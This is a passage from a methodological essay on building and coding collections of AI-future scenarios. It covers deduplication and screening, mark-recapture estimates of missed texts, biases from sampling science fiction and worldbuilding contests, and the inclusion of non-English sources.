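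Machine-written pages cause the opposite problem. A language model can produce any number of scenarios with almost no effort, so a web search may return many pages that reword a famous story. Excluding all machine-written text would also exclude serious work. Language models wrote most of the prose in the RAND report, for example, while Sarma and colleagues directed, checked and revised it. A more workable rule is to require a named person or organisation that takes responsibility for the text, and at least one event or outcome not copied from an earlier scenario. Where authors declare that they used a language model, the compiler can record this and later recount the cells without those texts.

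### Duplicates, versions and screening

PRISMA distinguishes a *record*, the title or abstract that a database lists, from a *report*, the document itself. Two records of the same report are duplicates. Software often finds duplicates by comparing DOIs, the codes that publishers assign to articles, but this misses reports published under more than one DOI. Page and colleagues published the same text of the PRISMA statement in at least three journals, under three DOIs and with titles that differ by a capital letter. The review by Barnett and colleagues likewise exists as a preprint and in the conference proceedings of October 2025. The compiler should also compare titles, authors and opening paragraphs.

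When a report is updated, the compiler has to decide whether to keep the earlier version. The Government Office for Science describes its 2026 scenarios as an update of the 2025 report, but it rewrote all the evidence behind them and split one of the five original uncertainties into two. Keeping only the latest version would lose futures that the office considered in 2023 and later dropped or changed. The collection should include both sets, with a note linking them so that they aren't counted as the work of independent authors.

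Researchers then read what is left. Two members of Barnett's team screened abstracts in batches of 50 until their decisions reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them then screened the remaining 355 alone. For the risk taxonomy, three people each screened all 1,452 documents, which takes far more work but gives an unusual text three chances to be included. High agreement doesn't prove the decisions are right, since two people with the same background may both reject the same unusual scenario.

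How the compiler records exclusions also matters. Barnett and colleagues give one reason for each paper they rejected. At the first stage they rejected 436, including 167 for not being full research articles. If they later decided to admit short papers, they couldn't tell from these counts how many of the 167 were about AI or about scenarios. Recording every condition that a text fails takes slightly longer but avoids this problem.

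Many compilers will want to use a language model for some of this work. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on automating reviews. Among papers since 2023 that relied on software products, 38.0% reported no evaluation of the tool, compared with 9.3% of papers that used language models. Zabaleta and Lin want reviewers to disclose the model, its instructions and its settings, and to test it more thoroughly when its output decides which texts stay in. For AI scenarios, people could check a random sample of the texts that the model rejected. Compilers who also use a model to suggest texts need to open each one to confirm that it exists, because the drafts for the RAND report sometimes cited papers that did not.

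### Estimating how many texts the search missed

Loe and Jensen (2015) say in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* that most researchers decide by intuition when to stop searching. Loe and Jensen propose using a method that biologists use to count animals. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch some more and see how many carry a mark. In a literature search, two people search separately, then compare their lists to see how many papers appear on both.

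Suppose one person finds 80 texts and the other finds 60, with 40 in common. (These are invented numbers, unrelated to the collection of 120 scenarios.) Together they have found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different texts. The second person found 40 of the first person's 80, or half. If that person found half of all the texts there are, the 60 must be half the total, which is therefore 120:

total ≈ 80 × 60 / 40 = 120

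By this estimate they have missed 20 texts and found 83%. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a slightly better formula that also gives the uncertainty. For these numbers it gives about 22 missing texts, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the true number could easily be 14 or 30.

Webster and Kemp apply their formula to a medical review in which one author found 177 papers and the other 265, with 171 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about four papers that both authors missed, beyond the 271 they found between them. But both chose from the same sample of about 8,000 papers, so the estimate covers only papers they overlooked in that sample.

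The method assumes that every text is equally easy to find, which is false for AI scenarios. Almost any search will turn up AI 2027, but few will find a forum post with two votes. When both people favour famous texts, they find many of the same ones, so the search looks more complete than it is and the estimated total is too low.

To see how large the error can be, divide the same 100 texts into famous and obscure ones and estimate each total separately:

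| Texts | First search | Second search | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 45 | 40 | 36 | 50 |
| Obscure | 35 | 20 | 4 | 175 |
| **Both groups** | **80** | **60** | **40** | **225** |

The total is now 225 instead of 120. The two people have missed 125 texts, all but one of them obscure. Obscure texts may also be the most likely to describe unusual futures, so the search could have covered the cells that look emptiest the worst. Separate estimates are better than a single one, but they can be very uncertain. With only four obscure texts in common, Webster and Kemp's formula gives a standard deviation of about 93 for the number missing.

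Webster and Kemp regard the simple estimate as a lower bound when some items are harder to find than others, and still think it better than no estimate. It can also be too high. If one person searches forums and the other searches government websites, their lists will hardly overlap, however thorough the searches are. With two texts in common instead of 40, the formula would give a total of 2,400. Both people should therefore search the same sources, each with their own terms and without seeing the other's list. The estimate doesn't cover texts that neither person could have found, such as a company's confidential scenarios.

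## Sampling science fiction and worldbuilding contests

Half of the 20 science fiction stories in the invented collection combine fast progress with rule by AI systems, while all 20 contest entries leave power with many actors. Novelists write what publishers will buy, contest entrants write what the organisers ask for, and someone then picks a few of the results for the collection. Any of these steps could produce this difference, even if novelists fear AI no more than contest entrants do.

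### The case for fiction and the case against it

Fiction writers describe futures that analysts leave out. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Shinichi Hoshi's "Voice Net" (1970), in which an AI system made up of telephone networks supplies recommendations and an economy of ratings, much as internet companies did decades later. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) argues more generally that film can serve powerful organisations and their ideologies, but can also help viewers think outside established categories.

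Osawa and colleagues also make much of the case against sampling science fiction. Its writers mainly aim to entertain, most are not technologists, and they may put the logic of a story ahead of how a real society would behave. A plot needs conflict, so a future in which AI improves slowly and nothing much goes wrong makes a poor novel. It also needs characters on a human scale, which favors robots that can talk to the hero over gradual changes such as falling wages. Of the 115 fictional AI systems the team studied, 46 were humanlike, and their most common job was housework.

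The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. In *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, it warns that vivid dystopias, such as those in films, can make people react to the possibility of a bad outcome and ignore its probability.

The two cases are compatible. Compilers can let fiction fill a cell, because a single novel is enough to show that someone has imagined a future. But the number of stories in the cell, like the number of other scenarios, is not evidence of what will happen.

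### Four collections of AI fiction

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. It sorts the ideas found in them into four pairs, each made up of a hope and a matching fear. For example, the hope of a life free of work is paired with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope of using AI to gain power over others is paired with the fear that AI will turn on us. Because every hope has exactly one fear, the scheme shows the range of ideas but can't show whether writers fear AI more often than they welcome it.

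Osawa and colleagues consulted 15 members of a Japanese association of science fiction writers and chose seven of them, six critics and one writer, to help select the AI systems. The criteria were diversity, impact on society and uniqueness. Diversity meant spreading the works across periods and media. A work with little impact could still qualify if it was unusual. Uniqueness meant choosing the original among similar AI systems. The team scored each system on traits such as consciousness, learning and connection to a network, and a clustering program divided them into four types: humans, machines, buddies such as a talking car, and infrastructure.

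Peiro and colleagues searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for keywords related to robots and artificial intelligence and found 113 films. They ran text-analysis software on 565 pages of plot synopses to group the films into six classes, then derived four representations of AI from those classes. Each representation treats AI as either an individual or a system, and as either for or against humanity. The number of films looks low for a database that covers millions, and a keyword search can miss films that nobody has labelled with those keywords. Osawa and colleagues rejected a search for the word "AI" because writers of early science fiction didn't use it.

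The fourth collection is *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, a web page by the research group AI Impacts. The group generally includes a work if its staff judge enough of it "plausible or correctly evocative" to be worth considering. It found mainstream fiction by asking on social media, and it also lists its own vignettes, short stories that writers revise in response to comments to make them more realistic. Readers can filter the list by categories such as "fast takeoff" and "government project", which makes it the closest of the four to a coded collection of scenarios. But AI Impacts says that the list is incomplete and many entries are unfinished. The plausibility rule also makes the list less useful for finding gaps, because it tends to exclude scenarios that the staff consider implausible, and people who follow an AI research group on social media probably recommend the same few books.

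| Collection | Size | How works got in | How it sorts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and Dihal | 300 works | Survey of fiction and non-fiction | Four hopes and four fears |
| Osawa and colleagues | 115 AI systems | Chosen with critics and a writer for diversity, impact and uniqueness | Four types of AI |
| Peiro and colleagues | 113 films | Keyword search of IMDb | Six classes, four representations |
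| AI Impacts | A growing list | Staff judgement, prominence and recommendations | Themes and scenario categories |

### Why choosing for variety spoils the counts

In the study by Osawa and colleagues, 40% of the AI systems were humanlike. This figure depends on how many different humanlike machines the critics thought worth including, so it can't be taken as the share of AI in science fiction that is humanlike.

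Suppose one catalogue lists 1,000 AI stories, of which 900 describe a revolt of the machines, 80 a faithful helper and 20 a merger of humans with machines. In a second catalogue, the numbers are 400, 350 and 250. Critics who pick ten clearly different stories of each kind from either catalogue will end up with 30 stories, a third of each kind. Nobody could tell from those 30 how common each kind was in the catalogue. Weighting the stories helps only if someone counts how many of each kind the catalogue holds.

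The uniqueness rule also distorts trends over time. In Osawa and colleagues' table, infrastructure makes up none of the 12 AI systems up to 1945, 14 of the 74 from then until 1995, and 11 of the 29 since. (Their text divides the same 115 works into 14, 64 and 37, so the exact counts are uncertain.) Writers may have turned to networked AI as computers spread, but the uniqueness rule would produce some of this rise anyway. A humanlike robot in a 2010 novel is rarely the first of its kind, so the critics would tend to leave it out, while they would include a new kind of networked AI.

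Such a selection can't date the first appearance of an idea with certainty either. The oldest work in the study is from 1912, so the study leaves out E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a vast machine houses and feeds almost everyone. That machine is infrastructure, though readers may disagree about whether it is an AI.

Choosing stories for variety is, however, an advantage when looking for gaps. If well-read critics look hard for unusual stories and still find none for a certain cell, that is better evidence of a gap than finding none in a few stories drawn at random. This holds only for the variables the critics had in mind. Osawa and colleagues asked for different kinds of intelligence, not for different speeds of progress or different holders of power, so their 115 systems could all belong to two or three cells of the invented table.

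### Canon, bestsellers, random draws and quotas

A compiler who wants counts that mean something has four main options.

A *canon* is a list of works that critics or institutions consider important. Osawa and colleagues used the Science Fiction Hall of Fame to limit their search, but found AI in fiction too varied for them to simply follow an existing standard. A canon is short and easy to defend, and it suits a study of the stories that later writers build on. It also reflects the taste of whoever compiled it, and recent work has had little time to be included.

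Bestseller lists show which books people bought, so they suit a compiler who wants to know which AI futures the public has encountered. However, they leave out most short stories, where an odd idea may have a better chance of publication because it doesn't have to sustain a whole novel.

A *random draw from a catalogue*, such as the Internet Speculative Fiction Database, lets the compiler estimate how common a future is among the listed works. The work is tedious because most science fiction is not about AI. If one story in twenty is, the compiler has to check about 400 to find 20. The compiler should also remove reprints before drawing, or a story that appears in ten anthologies will have ten chances of being drawn. The result describes only the catalogue, which may list little fiction written in languages other than English, even in translation.

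A *quota by decade* fixes how many works to take from each period, so that recent titles don't swamp older ones. The compiler must then undo the quota when calculating overall shares. Suppose a catalogue has 50 AI stories from the 1950s and 500 from the 2010s, and the compiler draws ten at random from each decade. Eight of the older stories and three of the newer ones end in a machine revolt. That is 11 out of 20, or 55%. But each older story stands for 5 in the catalogue and each newer one for 50, so the better estimate is:

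(8 × 5 + 3 × 50) / 550 = 190 / 550 ≈ 35%

The most useful way to search for neglected futures is probably to draw a random sample of stories and have critics choose a separate set for variety. The random sample shows which futures are common, and the critics can then look for stories about the kinds of future it missed. The compiler must label the two sets and keep their counts separate.

### The rules of the 2022 worldbuilding contest

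Contest organisers influence what people write before any compiler selects from it. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute ran a contest in *worldbuilding*, which means inventing a detailed and consistent world as the setting for stories. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams took part, made up of 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 entries became finalists. The institute had announced 18 prizes, plus up to five more at the judges' discretion.

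It asked for futures that were both plausible and "aspirational", and every entry had to accept these ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for five years or more.
- Technology is progressing fast, and AI is changing one sector of the world after another.
- The US, the EU and China maintain a stable but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rapidly becoming major players.
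- Problems remain, but there has been no major war or other global catastrophe.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

Each team also had to write a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events for every year and one figure, such as a 25% rise in GDP. Judges marked down entries that covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified those that covered fewer than ten. Teams also submitted two short stories about a day in someone's life in 2045, answers to a set of questions, and an original piece of art, music or video.

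These entries are unusually easy to code, and few cells of the coding sheet will need an "unknown". The timeline shows how the future comes about and how fast, which many forum posts don't explain. The questions cover whether a single AI system is much more powerful than the rest, as well as inequality, human rights and life expectancy.

But the rules also create *structural zeros*, cells that are empty because the source's rules forbade such scenarios. If the US, the EU and China balance each other, no single actor can hold power, so both one-actor cells of the invented table must be empty. The rules also nearly exclude the two cells for rule by AI systems. Even a benevolent AI government, which might not count as a dystopia, would hardly fit with a balance between three human powers, and the institute asked every team how its world had kept AGI "safe and controlled". All 20 of the invented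 contest entries are in the remaining two of the six cells.

A compiler who overlooks the contest's rules will misread the totals. With the contest entries, 46 of the 120 invented scenarios (38%) spread power among many actors. Without them, 26 of 100 (26%) do. The contest supplies half of the 28 scenarios that combine fast progress with many actors, and its rules excluded entries from four other cells.

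Whether the contest has structural zeros depends on which variable the compiler codes. If the compiler coded the number of leading AI systems instead of who holds power, that variable would have no structural zeros, because the institute let teams choose between one dominant system and many. For the date of AGI, every date after 2040 would be a structural zero, and so would a future without AGI.

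The rules may also exclude fast progress, but this is less clear. One commenter on the announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and a complete transformation of the world soon after, so they thought no plausible story could satisfy the rules. Another replied with a common definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it doubles over two. If AGI arrived halfway through the eight-year doubling and the next doubling took two years, a society could live with AGI for six years before growth became explosive. Someone who had helped write the rules defended them as "varying one thing at a time", with the rest of the world much as it is now. A coder who used the first commenter's definition of fast progress would have to reclassify the 14 contest entries that the invented table lists as fast, and a fifth cell would become a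 structural zero.

The rules may also distort variables that they don't mention. A third commenter feared that entrants would reach a good future by assuming that everything hard was easy, such as that AI systems readily adopt human goals or that a small disaster warns everyone in time. He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID-19. They would have imagined a less infectious and less deadly virus, and a government that planned on that basis would have chosen the wrong policies. These biases are harder to correct than structural zeros because they don't appear in the rules. If most contest entries describe AI systems that are easy to control, the compiler can't tell whether the writers believe this or assumed it to get a happy ending.

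### What is lost by coding only the finalists

The institute presented 20 of the 144 entries as finalists, so a compiler who codes only these omits 86% of the entries. The omission is not random, because the judges wanted plausible and attractive worlds, and the rejected entries may well include those that stretched the rules furthest. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast about the contest, covers only eight worlds, which the institute describes as "diverse". A compiler who relied on the podcast would therefore have about 6% of the entries, selected for variety.

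The finalists still differ a good deal. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner, himself a finalist, describes his favourites. In one, AGI has little practical effect while narrower AI remakes the world, and most people neither know nor care about the difference. An entry from a Kenyan team replaces today's political divisions with "digital nations". In Wagner's own world, governments use prediction markets and AI tools to make wiser decisions, and then agree on a plan for developing superintelligence safely. He conceded in the discussion under the announcement that he too was in some respects "playing on easy mode".

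A coding scheme that records only speed and power would put most of these worlds in the same one or two cells. The worlds differ in their institutions, which the rules left open. To learn anything from contest entries, the compiler needs at least one variable on which the rules allowed entrants to differ, such as which new institution mattered most, a question the institute asked every team.

Some people never entered. The commenter who thought the rules implausible had little reason to take part. Others said they could write but had no talent for art or music, although teams could share the work. People who already worked on the subject may also have found it easier to win a prize, though the institute had hoped to find collaborators outside its existing network. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a team including researchers from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study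 of existential risk, won a second prize. Namgyal and Hanschke, then doctoral students in AI at Bristol, were on a team that won third place.

The best remedy is to ask the organisers for all the entries. If they have kept the entries but can't share them, they may agree to count how many fall in each cell. Failing that, the compiler should label the 20 texts "finalists" rather than "contest entries", since finalists may differ from the entries as a whole.

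### Contests with other briefs

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute asked for nearly the opposite in another contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024). Entrants had to answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The most important criterion was how well an entry conveyed the risks. According to the brief, humanity should expect to lose control by default if it creates agents more capable than people in every way. The judges chose six winners and seven honourable mentions from over 180 entries.

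These rules discouraged reassuring futures but did not forbid them. The institute suggested that entrants might address arguments against the risks, and one judge praised a short story because "it has some hope in the end". So a cell for safe superintelligence could be nearly empty in this contest, but the rules did not make it a structural zero.

Many of the entries are not scenarios. The six winners include an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a film about television writers who have to turn a superintelligence into a villain. At least three of the winners depict a future: a set of magazine covers from years to come, a story in which a president announces a "Great Plan" that nobody may question, and a graphic novel set on a spaceship in 2052. A compiler who coded all six would leave most fields blank for the interview and the film.

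The institute's 2025 contest was about a single essay by Anthony Aguirre, who was also a judge. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* required entries to engage with the essay's ideas, especially its call to "close the gates" on AGI and superintelligence. One suggested format was a story told in 2050 about how humanity came to flourish. An obvious plot for that story is that governments stop AGI, which the 2022 rules did not allow.

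The contest with the most prize money asked for optimism. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* announced a $3.5 million competition in 2026 for three-minute films or trailers with a "compelling, hopeful vision" of a future that technology makes possible. The 2024 contest on risks offered $70,000. According to Observer's *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative* (2026), XPRIZE's founder Peter Diamandis hopes to "flood" YouTube with positive visions. If he succeeds, anyone who counts AI films on YouTube will find more optimism than before, even if film-makers' expectations have not changed.

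| Contest | What entrants had to describe | Entries | What the organisers selected or offered | Futures forbidden or discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | A plausible, aspirational 2045 with AGI | 144 teams | 20 finalists | Forbidden: one dominant power, major war, no AGI by 2040 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Superintelligence and how it might threaten humanity | Over 180 | 6 winners, 7 honourable mentions | Discouraged: safe superintelligence |
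| Keep The Future Human, 2025 | The ideas of an essay against AGI | – | 15 prizes, up to 5 more | Discouraged: AGI that turns out well |
| XPRIZE, 2026 | A hopeful future with technology | Over 2,500 | 5 top prizes, 10 smaller ones | Discouraged: bleak endings |

The XPRIZE brief doesn't specify who holds power, so it rules out none of the six cells in the invented table. Newsroom America's *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) describes the winner, chosen from more than 2,500 entries. In the winning story, an eleven-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice in code, and the resulting AI spreads through the town's networks and quietly looks after everyone. Two coders classifying this story might well disagree about whether the AI holds power.

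Diamandis said that all the trailers would go on YouTube, which would have let compilers code more than just the finalists. But after complaints about some of them, XPRIZE removed from its playlist those it considered inconsistent with its values. A compiler who saved the playlist before the removals may have trailers that later compilers cannot find.

For each contest, the compiler should save the brief along with the entries and note which values of each variable the brief forbade, rewarded or left open. Only choices among the values left open can show much about what entrants would have imagined unprompted, and even then entrants may have chosen what they thought would win.

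## Adding sources in languages other than English

Ten of the 120 invented scenarios come from sources in languages other than English. Many real collections would contain none, even if the compiler had no rule excluding them.

Search terms are one reason collections miss sources in other languages. Even in English, no single phrase finds most AI scenarios, and a word-for-word translation of one may do no better. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, an account of a 2020 seminar, summarises a talk in which the scholar Wu Yan said that Chinese stories from before the late 1970s blurred the boundaries between computers, robots and artificial intelligence. A common Chinese nickname for the computer means "electronic brain". Some of these stories use the Chinese term for "artificial intelligence", but a compiler who searched only for that term would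 miss the rest.

Databases are another cause, because journal databases often give a foreign article an English title and abstract, but a Korean novel or a page on a Brazilian ministry's website usually has neither. Compilers also hear about new texts through media they can read. Song writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that few if any of the discussions among Chinese philosophers about the threats of AI have reached Western-language media. A compiler who reads only English could follow every reference they found and still miss these discussions.

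### Chinese science fiction in translation

Many compilers will rely on translations, and publishers and translators choose which works get translated. An interviewer for SFRA Review, a journal of science fiction research, counted more than 200 English translations of Chinese science fiction but only 34 French ones, of works by twelve authors. Two compilers, one using English translations and the other French, could apply the same inclusion rule and still get different ideas of what Chinese writers imagine.

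Some stories get translated by chance. Alec Ash met the writer Fei Dao at a Christmas party in Beijing in 2012, as he recalls in *The Storytelling Robot* (Fei Dao and Ash, 2025), and later translated two of his stories. He liked the challenge of translating their quiet humour and melancholy. That is a good reason to translate them, but it doesn't make them typical of Chinese writing about AI.

In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, Nummi (2022) examined two stories, one by Fei Dao and one by Xia Jia, to learn how people in China picture AI. Ken Liu translated both. Two stories are too few to show how common the futures they depict are in Chinese fiction.

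Chinese readers have far more AI stories to choose from. The anthology "Artificial Gods" alone contains 14 by 12 Chinese writers, according to Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*, which is more than all the non-English texts in the invented collection. An editor chose these stories too, but for a Chinese publisher.

### Research outside the English-speaking world

*AI Narratives* (2020) is a scholarly book of 16 chapters on stories about intelligent machines. Its editors limited it to the English-speaking West, as Henrickson (2020) notes in a review. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where two of the editors worked, then set up a project to study such stories in the rest of the world. The Centre's *Global AI Narratives* describes the plan to hold ten workshops outside the UK and North America for science fiction scholars, writers, artists,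 philosophers, anthropologists and AI researchers.

*Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021) combines a review of the literature on the Middle East and North Africa with material from a workshop held in Cairo in October 2019, with talks in English or Arabic. Experts suggested many of the examples, as with the AI systems that Osawa and colleagues chose with Japanese critics, so counting the examples would mean little.

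The project led to the book *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. Its 25 chapters cover material from ancient philosophy to policy papers, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but they cover the world unevenly. The table of contents in CommBox's *Imagining AI* (2023) lists four chapters on China, as many as on Africa, the Middle East and South Asia combined. The only chapter on South Asia is about the fiction of one writer, Satyajit Ray. In an admiring review, *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, Ho and Hoang (2024) point out a chapter comparing the words for intelligent machines in five language groups. This comparison would help anyone choosing search terms.

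The more recent *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) introduces ten studies. Three are about Japan, three about China, one about South Korea and one about India, and the other two compare several countries.

The table lists some of the futures and roles for AI that these researchers describe.

| Work | What it describes | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| *Al Nihaya*, an Egyptian television series | In 2120 the US has broken up, and Arab states fight a successful war for Jerusalem | Dihal and colleagues |
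| *Speculative Data Futures*, three stories by Arab women | In one, Syria is rebuilt from the memories of refugees, collected through implanted chips | Dihal and colleagues |
| *Red Star Over America*, a Chinese novel by Han Song | In 2066 the US is in a civil war, while China is a superpower under an AI that plans everyone's life | Nummi |
| "The Rooster Prince", a Chinese story by Shuang Chimu | Three laws require robots to observe propriety | Ho and Hoang |
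| Japanese government documents, 2021–2024 | AI helps an ageing and shrinking population | Schneider and Yu |
| Online discussions among Chinese technology workers | Workers plan for their own jobs and mock their employers' visions of AI | Schneider and Yu |

Refugees, Arab governments and ordinary technology workers have little part in the American and British scenarios described so far, and in AI 2027 the US is a leading power rather than a failed state. It is less certain that such futures are rare in English generally. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives* reports that earlier research found the dominant English-language stories focused on humanlike robots and a narrow range of people. That finding is about the dominant stories, and lesser-known English novels may well include such futures.

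Much of this variety would disappear in the invented table. Han Song's novel would go under "AI systems", or under "one actor" if the coder decided that China's leaders were still in charge. Both columns already have many scenarios. To make use of the new texts, the compiler needs variables such as which countries gain or lose power and what work AI does.

Sources in other languages are also not necessarily independent of English-language ones. *Al Nihaya* borrows heavily from *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *Star Wars*. At the 2020 seminar, the novelist Chen Qiufan said that a whole generation of Chinese science fiction writers began by imitating Western ones, and Xia Jia denied that there was any essential "Chineseness". Dihal and colleagues point out that even France's national AI strategy refers to English-language science fiction.

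Compilers should be especially careful with claims about whole cultures. For example, they shouldn't infer a "Chinese view" of AI from philosophy when they could code Chinese stories. Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, an account of an earlier workshop, suggests that Chinese philosophy and religion favour seeing AI as a collaborator, while the West sees it as a slave. It relies mainly on old beliefs about spirits and immortals, who are often friendly in Chinese mythology. But Wu Yan found that the machines in early Chinese science fiction were mostly obedient servants, and in the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth*, an AI system calculates that it should abandon the people on Earth. These examples don't fit the suggestion, though they don't refute it.

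### Plans, policy papers and other non-fiction

Fiction is easier to find in translation than official documents, so a compiler may end up comparing British government reports with Chinese novels. Any differences could then be due to the type of text rather than the country. The compiler should look for non-fiction in each language as well.

China's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) sets out how the country is to become a leader in AI by 2030, as Nummi explains. It describes a goal and a way to reach it, so a compiler could code it as a normative scenario. But one plan doesn't represent all official thinking in China. In one of the studies that Schneider and Yu introduce, Jiaxi Hou reviewed national and local policies on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) from 2021 to 2024. She found them often ambiguous and inconsistent, partly because local authorities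 have their own visions.

Diletta Fabiani studied Japanese official documents and parliamentary debates from Fumio Kishida's time as prime minister. The government presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, much as earlier research would suggest. It also wanted Japan to lead in writing international rules, and preferred light regulation that would help people adopt AI. Fabiani concluded that the government was promoting AI more than the population was, so these documents are poor evidence of what the Japanese public expects.

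Older books count too if the target population includes them. Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, which Ho and Hoang call speculative non-fiction, appeared in Polish in 1964.

A strategy usually describes one desired future, while the British government's set describes five alternatives. To find sets of alternatives, the compiler could ask local researchers which ministries, universities and companies have foresight units. Global Voices' *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* (2024) may also provide leads. It has a public dataset and is part of a project that tracks public claims about data and its use in government in El Salvador, Brazil, Turkey, Sudan and India.

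A report about a region may come from outside it. Kenney, Awad and colleagues wrote *AI Futures Arab Region* for the UN's commission for Western Asia, with partner organisations in Washington, Madrid, Geneva and Beirut. One co-author, the Cairo economist Nagla Rizk, also co-wrote the report on the Cairo workshop. A compiler should record where the authors work and what language they wrote in, as well as which countries they wrote about.

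### What medical researchers found

Medical reviewers face the same problem, and several have tested how much it matters by comparing reviews that include trials published in other languages with reviews that leave them out. In 1995, Grégoire and colleagues examined 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. According to *Chinese journals*, a guide for epidemiologists, only one of the 36 would have reached a different conclusion if it had not excluded studies because of their language.

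Later work mostly agrees. *How to conduct systematic reviews more expeditiously?* reports that Moher and colleagues found language restrictions made no difference to reviews of conventional treatments but substantially changed the results of reviews of complementary and alternative medicine. According to *Expediting systematic reviews*, Jüni and colleagues found that excluding non-English trials led to more cautious estimates of how well treatments work. *Quality of systematic reviews on timing of complementary feeding* notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide for medical reviewers, still warns of possible bias. Even so, a reviewer of ordinary drug trials who reads only English will probably lose little.

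This probably does not hold for imagined futures. A meta-analysis estimates an average, which one more trial rarely changes much. For example, if 20 equally weighted trials show a mean improvement of 10 points, adding a Polish trial that shows a 4-point improvement lowers the mean to about 9.7. In a table of scenarios, however, a single Polish novel can fill an empty cell.

Medical researchers also have reasons to publish in English that novelists and ministries don't share. *Analysis of the Modified Rankin Scale in Randomised Controlled Trials*, a review of stroke trials, left out non-English papers, but only 8 of its 192 search results were in other languages. Novels and government plans mostly stay in the language of their intended readers. Jüni and colleagues thought the need to include non-English studies might depend on whether the relevant literature was mostly in English.

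The medical result could still apply to some questions. If writers everywhere borrow from the same Hollywood films, adding languages may change few cells. The compiler can check this by counting the cells with and without the non-English texts.

### How to search in other languages

For each language, the compiler should find at least two people who read it well and know what people publish in it. They should write the search terms, starting with the words for AI used in a few texts that certainly belong in the collection. They should also help decide which texts qualify. For example, the Saudi novelist Yasser Bahjatt insists that his bestseller about a jinn, a spirit in Arabic mythology, is science fiction because it explains jinn through speculative science. A foreign compiler would probably have classified it as fantasy and excluded it without reading it.

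Local compilers will also know where written texts are not enough. Dihal and colleagues explain that Arabic literature and newspapers mostly use Modern Standard Arabic, while television series often use local dialects. A search of books and newspapers would miss the television series *Al Nihaya*.

The compiler should then set a quota for each language to avoid spending all the time on the easiest one. The quota needs to be fairly large. If 5% of the texts in a language describe a certain future, a random sample of ten texts has a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰), and a sample of 30 has a 21% chance. Reducing the chance to below 5% takes about 60 texts. As with quotas by decade, the compiler has to correct for these quotas when calculating overall shares.

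Machine translation makes such quotas affordable, but it can mislead coders. In Han Song's novel, aliens declare China to be *fudi*, the Land of Promise, but Nummi notes that the word is also a euphemism for a cemetery. A coder who saw only "Land of Promise" might record a happy ending. Translation can also make a Chinese programmer's satirical joke look like a forecast. To catch such errors, someone who reads the language can code a random sample from the originals while another coder works from translations of the same texts. If their codes often differ on a variable, people should code that variable from the originals.

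A collection should record titles and names in both the original script and English. Fei Dao's "The Storytelling Robot" and "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" could be two stories or two translations of one, and the Chinese titles would show which. Names can vary in English too. Chen Qiufan, for example, also appears as Stanley Chan.

Finally, the compiler should publish a list of what nobody searched. Medical reviewers often neglect this. *The assessment of language restrictions in abstracts of systematic reviews in dentistry* found that 79% of abstracts gave no information about language limits. An invented list for AI scenarios might look like this:

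| Language | Searched | Not searched |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Story anthologies, national AI plans | Provincial plans, web novels, company reports |
| Arabic | Novels and newspapers in Modern Standard Arabic | Television, films, anything in dialect |
| Spanish | Government reports from Spain and Mexico | Fiction, all other countries |
| Hindi, Swahili, Indonesian | Nothing | Everything |

### Ten texts for most of the world

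The invented collection falls far short of this, because it puts all ten of its "non-English sources" in a single group, which might include a Japanese policy paper, a Chilean novel and a Russian blog post. The category also confuses language with type of text, since a Chinese science fiction novel is both science fiction and non-English. Language and source type should have separate columns, so that the compiler can compare Chinese novels with English ones.

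Six of the ten texts describe slow progress, but this does not show that people outside the English-speaking world expect AI to develop slowly. Even if someone had drawn the ten at random from all non-English scenarios, the true share describing slow progress could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In practice, the texts are more likely to come from the two or three languages that the compiler's friends can read. With so few texts, it is better to name each one and its language, use it to show that someone has imagined a particular future, and give no percentages.

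## Measuring how far a few communities dominate

In the invented collection, 40 of the 120 texts are forum posts, and 20 of those posts describe fast progress that ends with AI systems in power. This agreement would be striking if 40 strangers had written the posts separately, but less so if the writers read the same forum, comment on one another's drafts and get grants from the same foundation.

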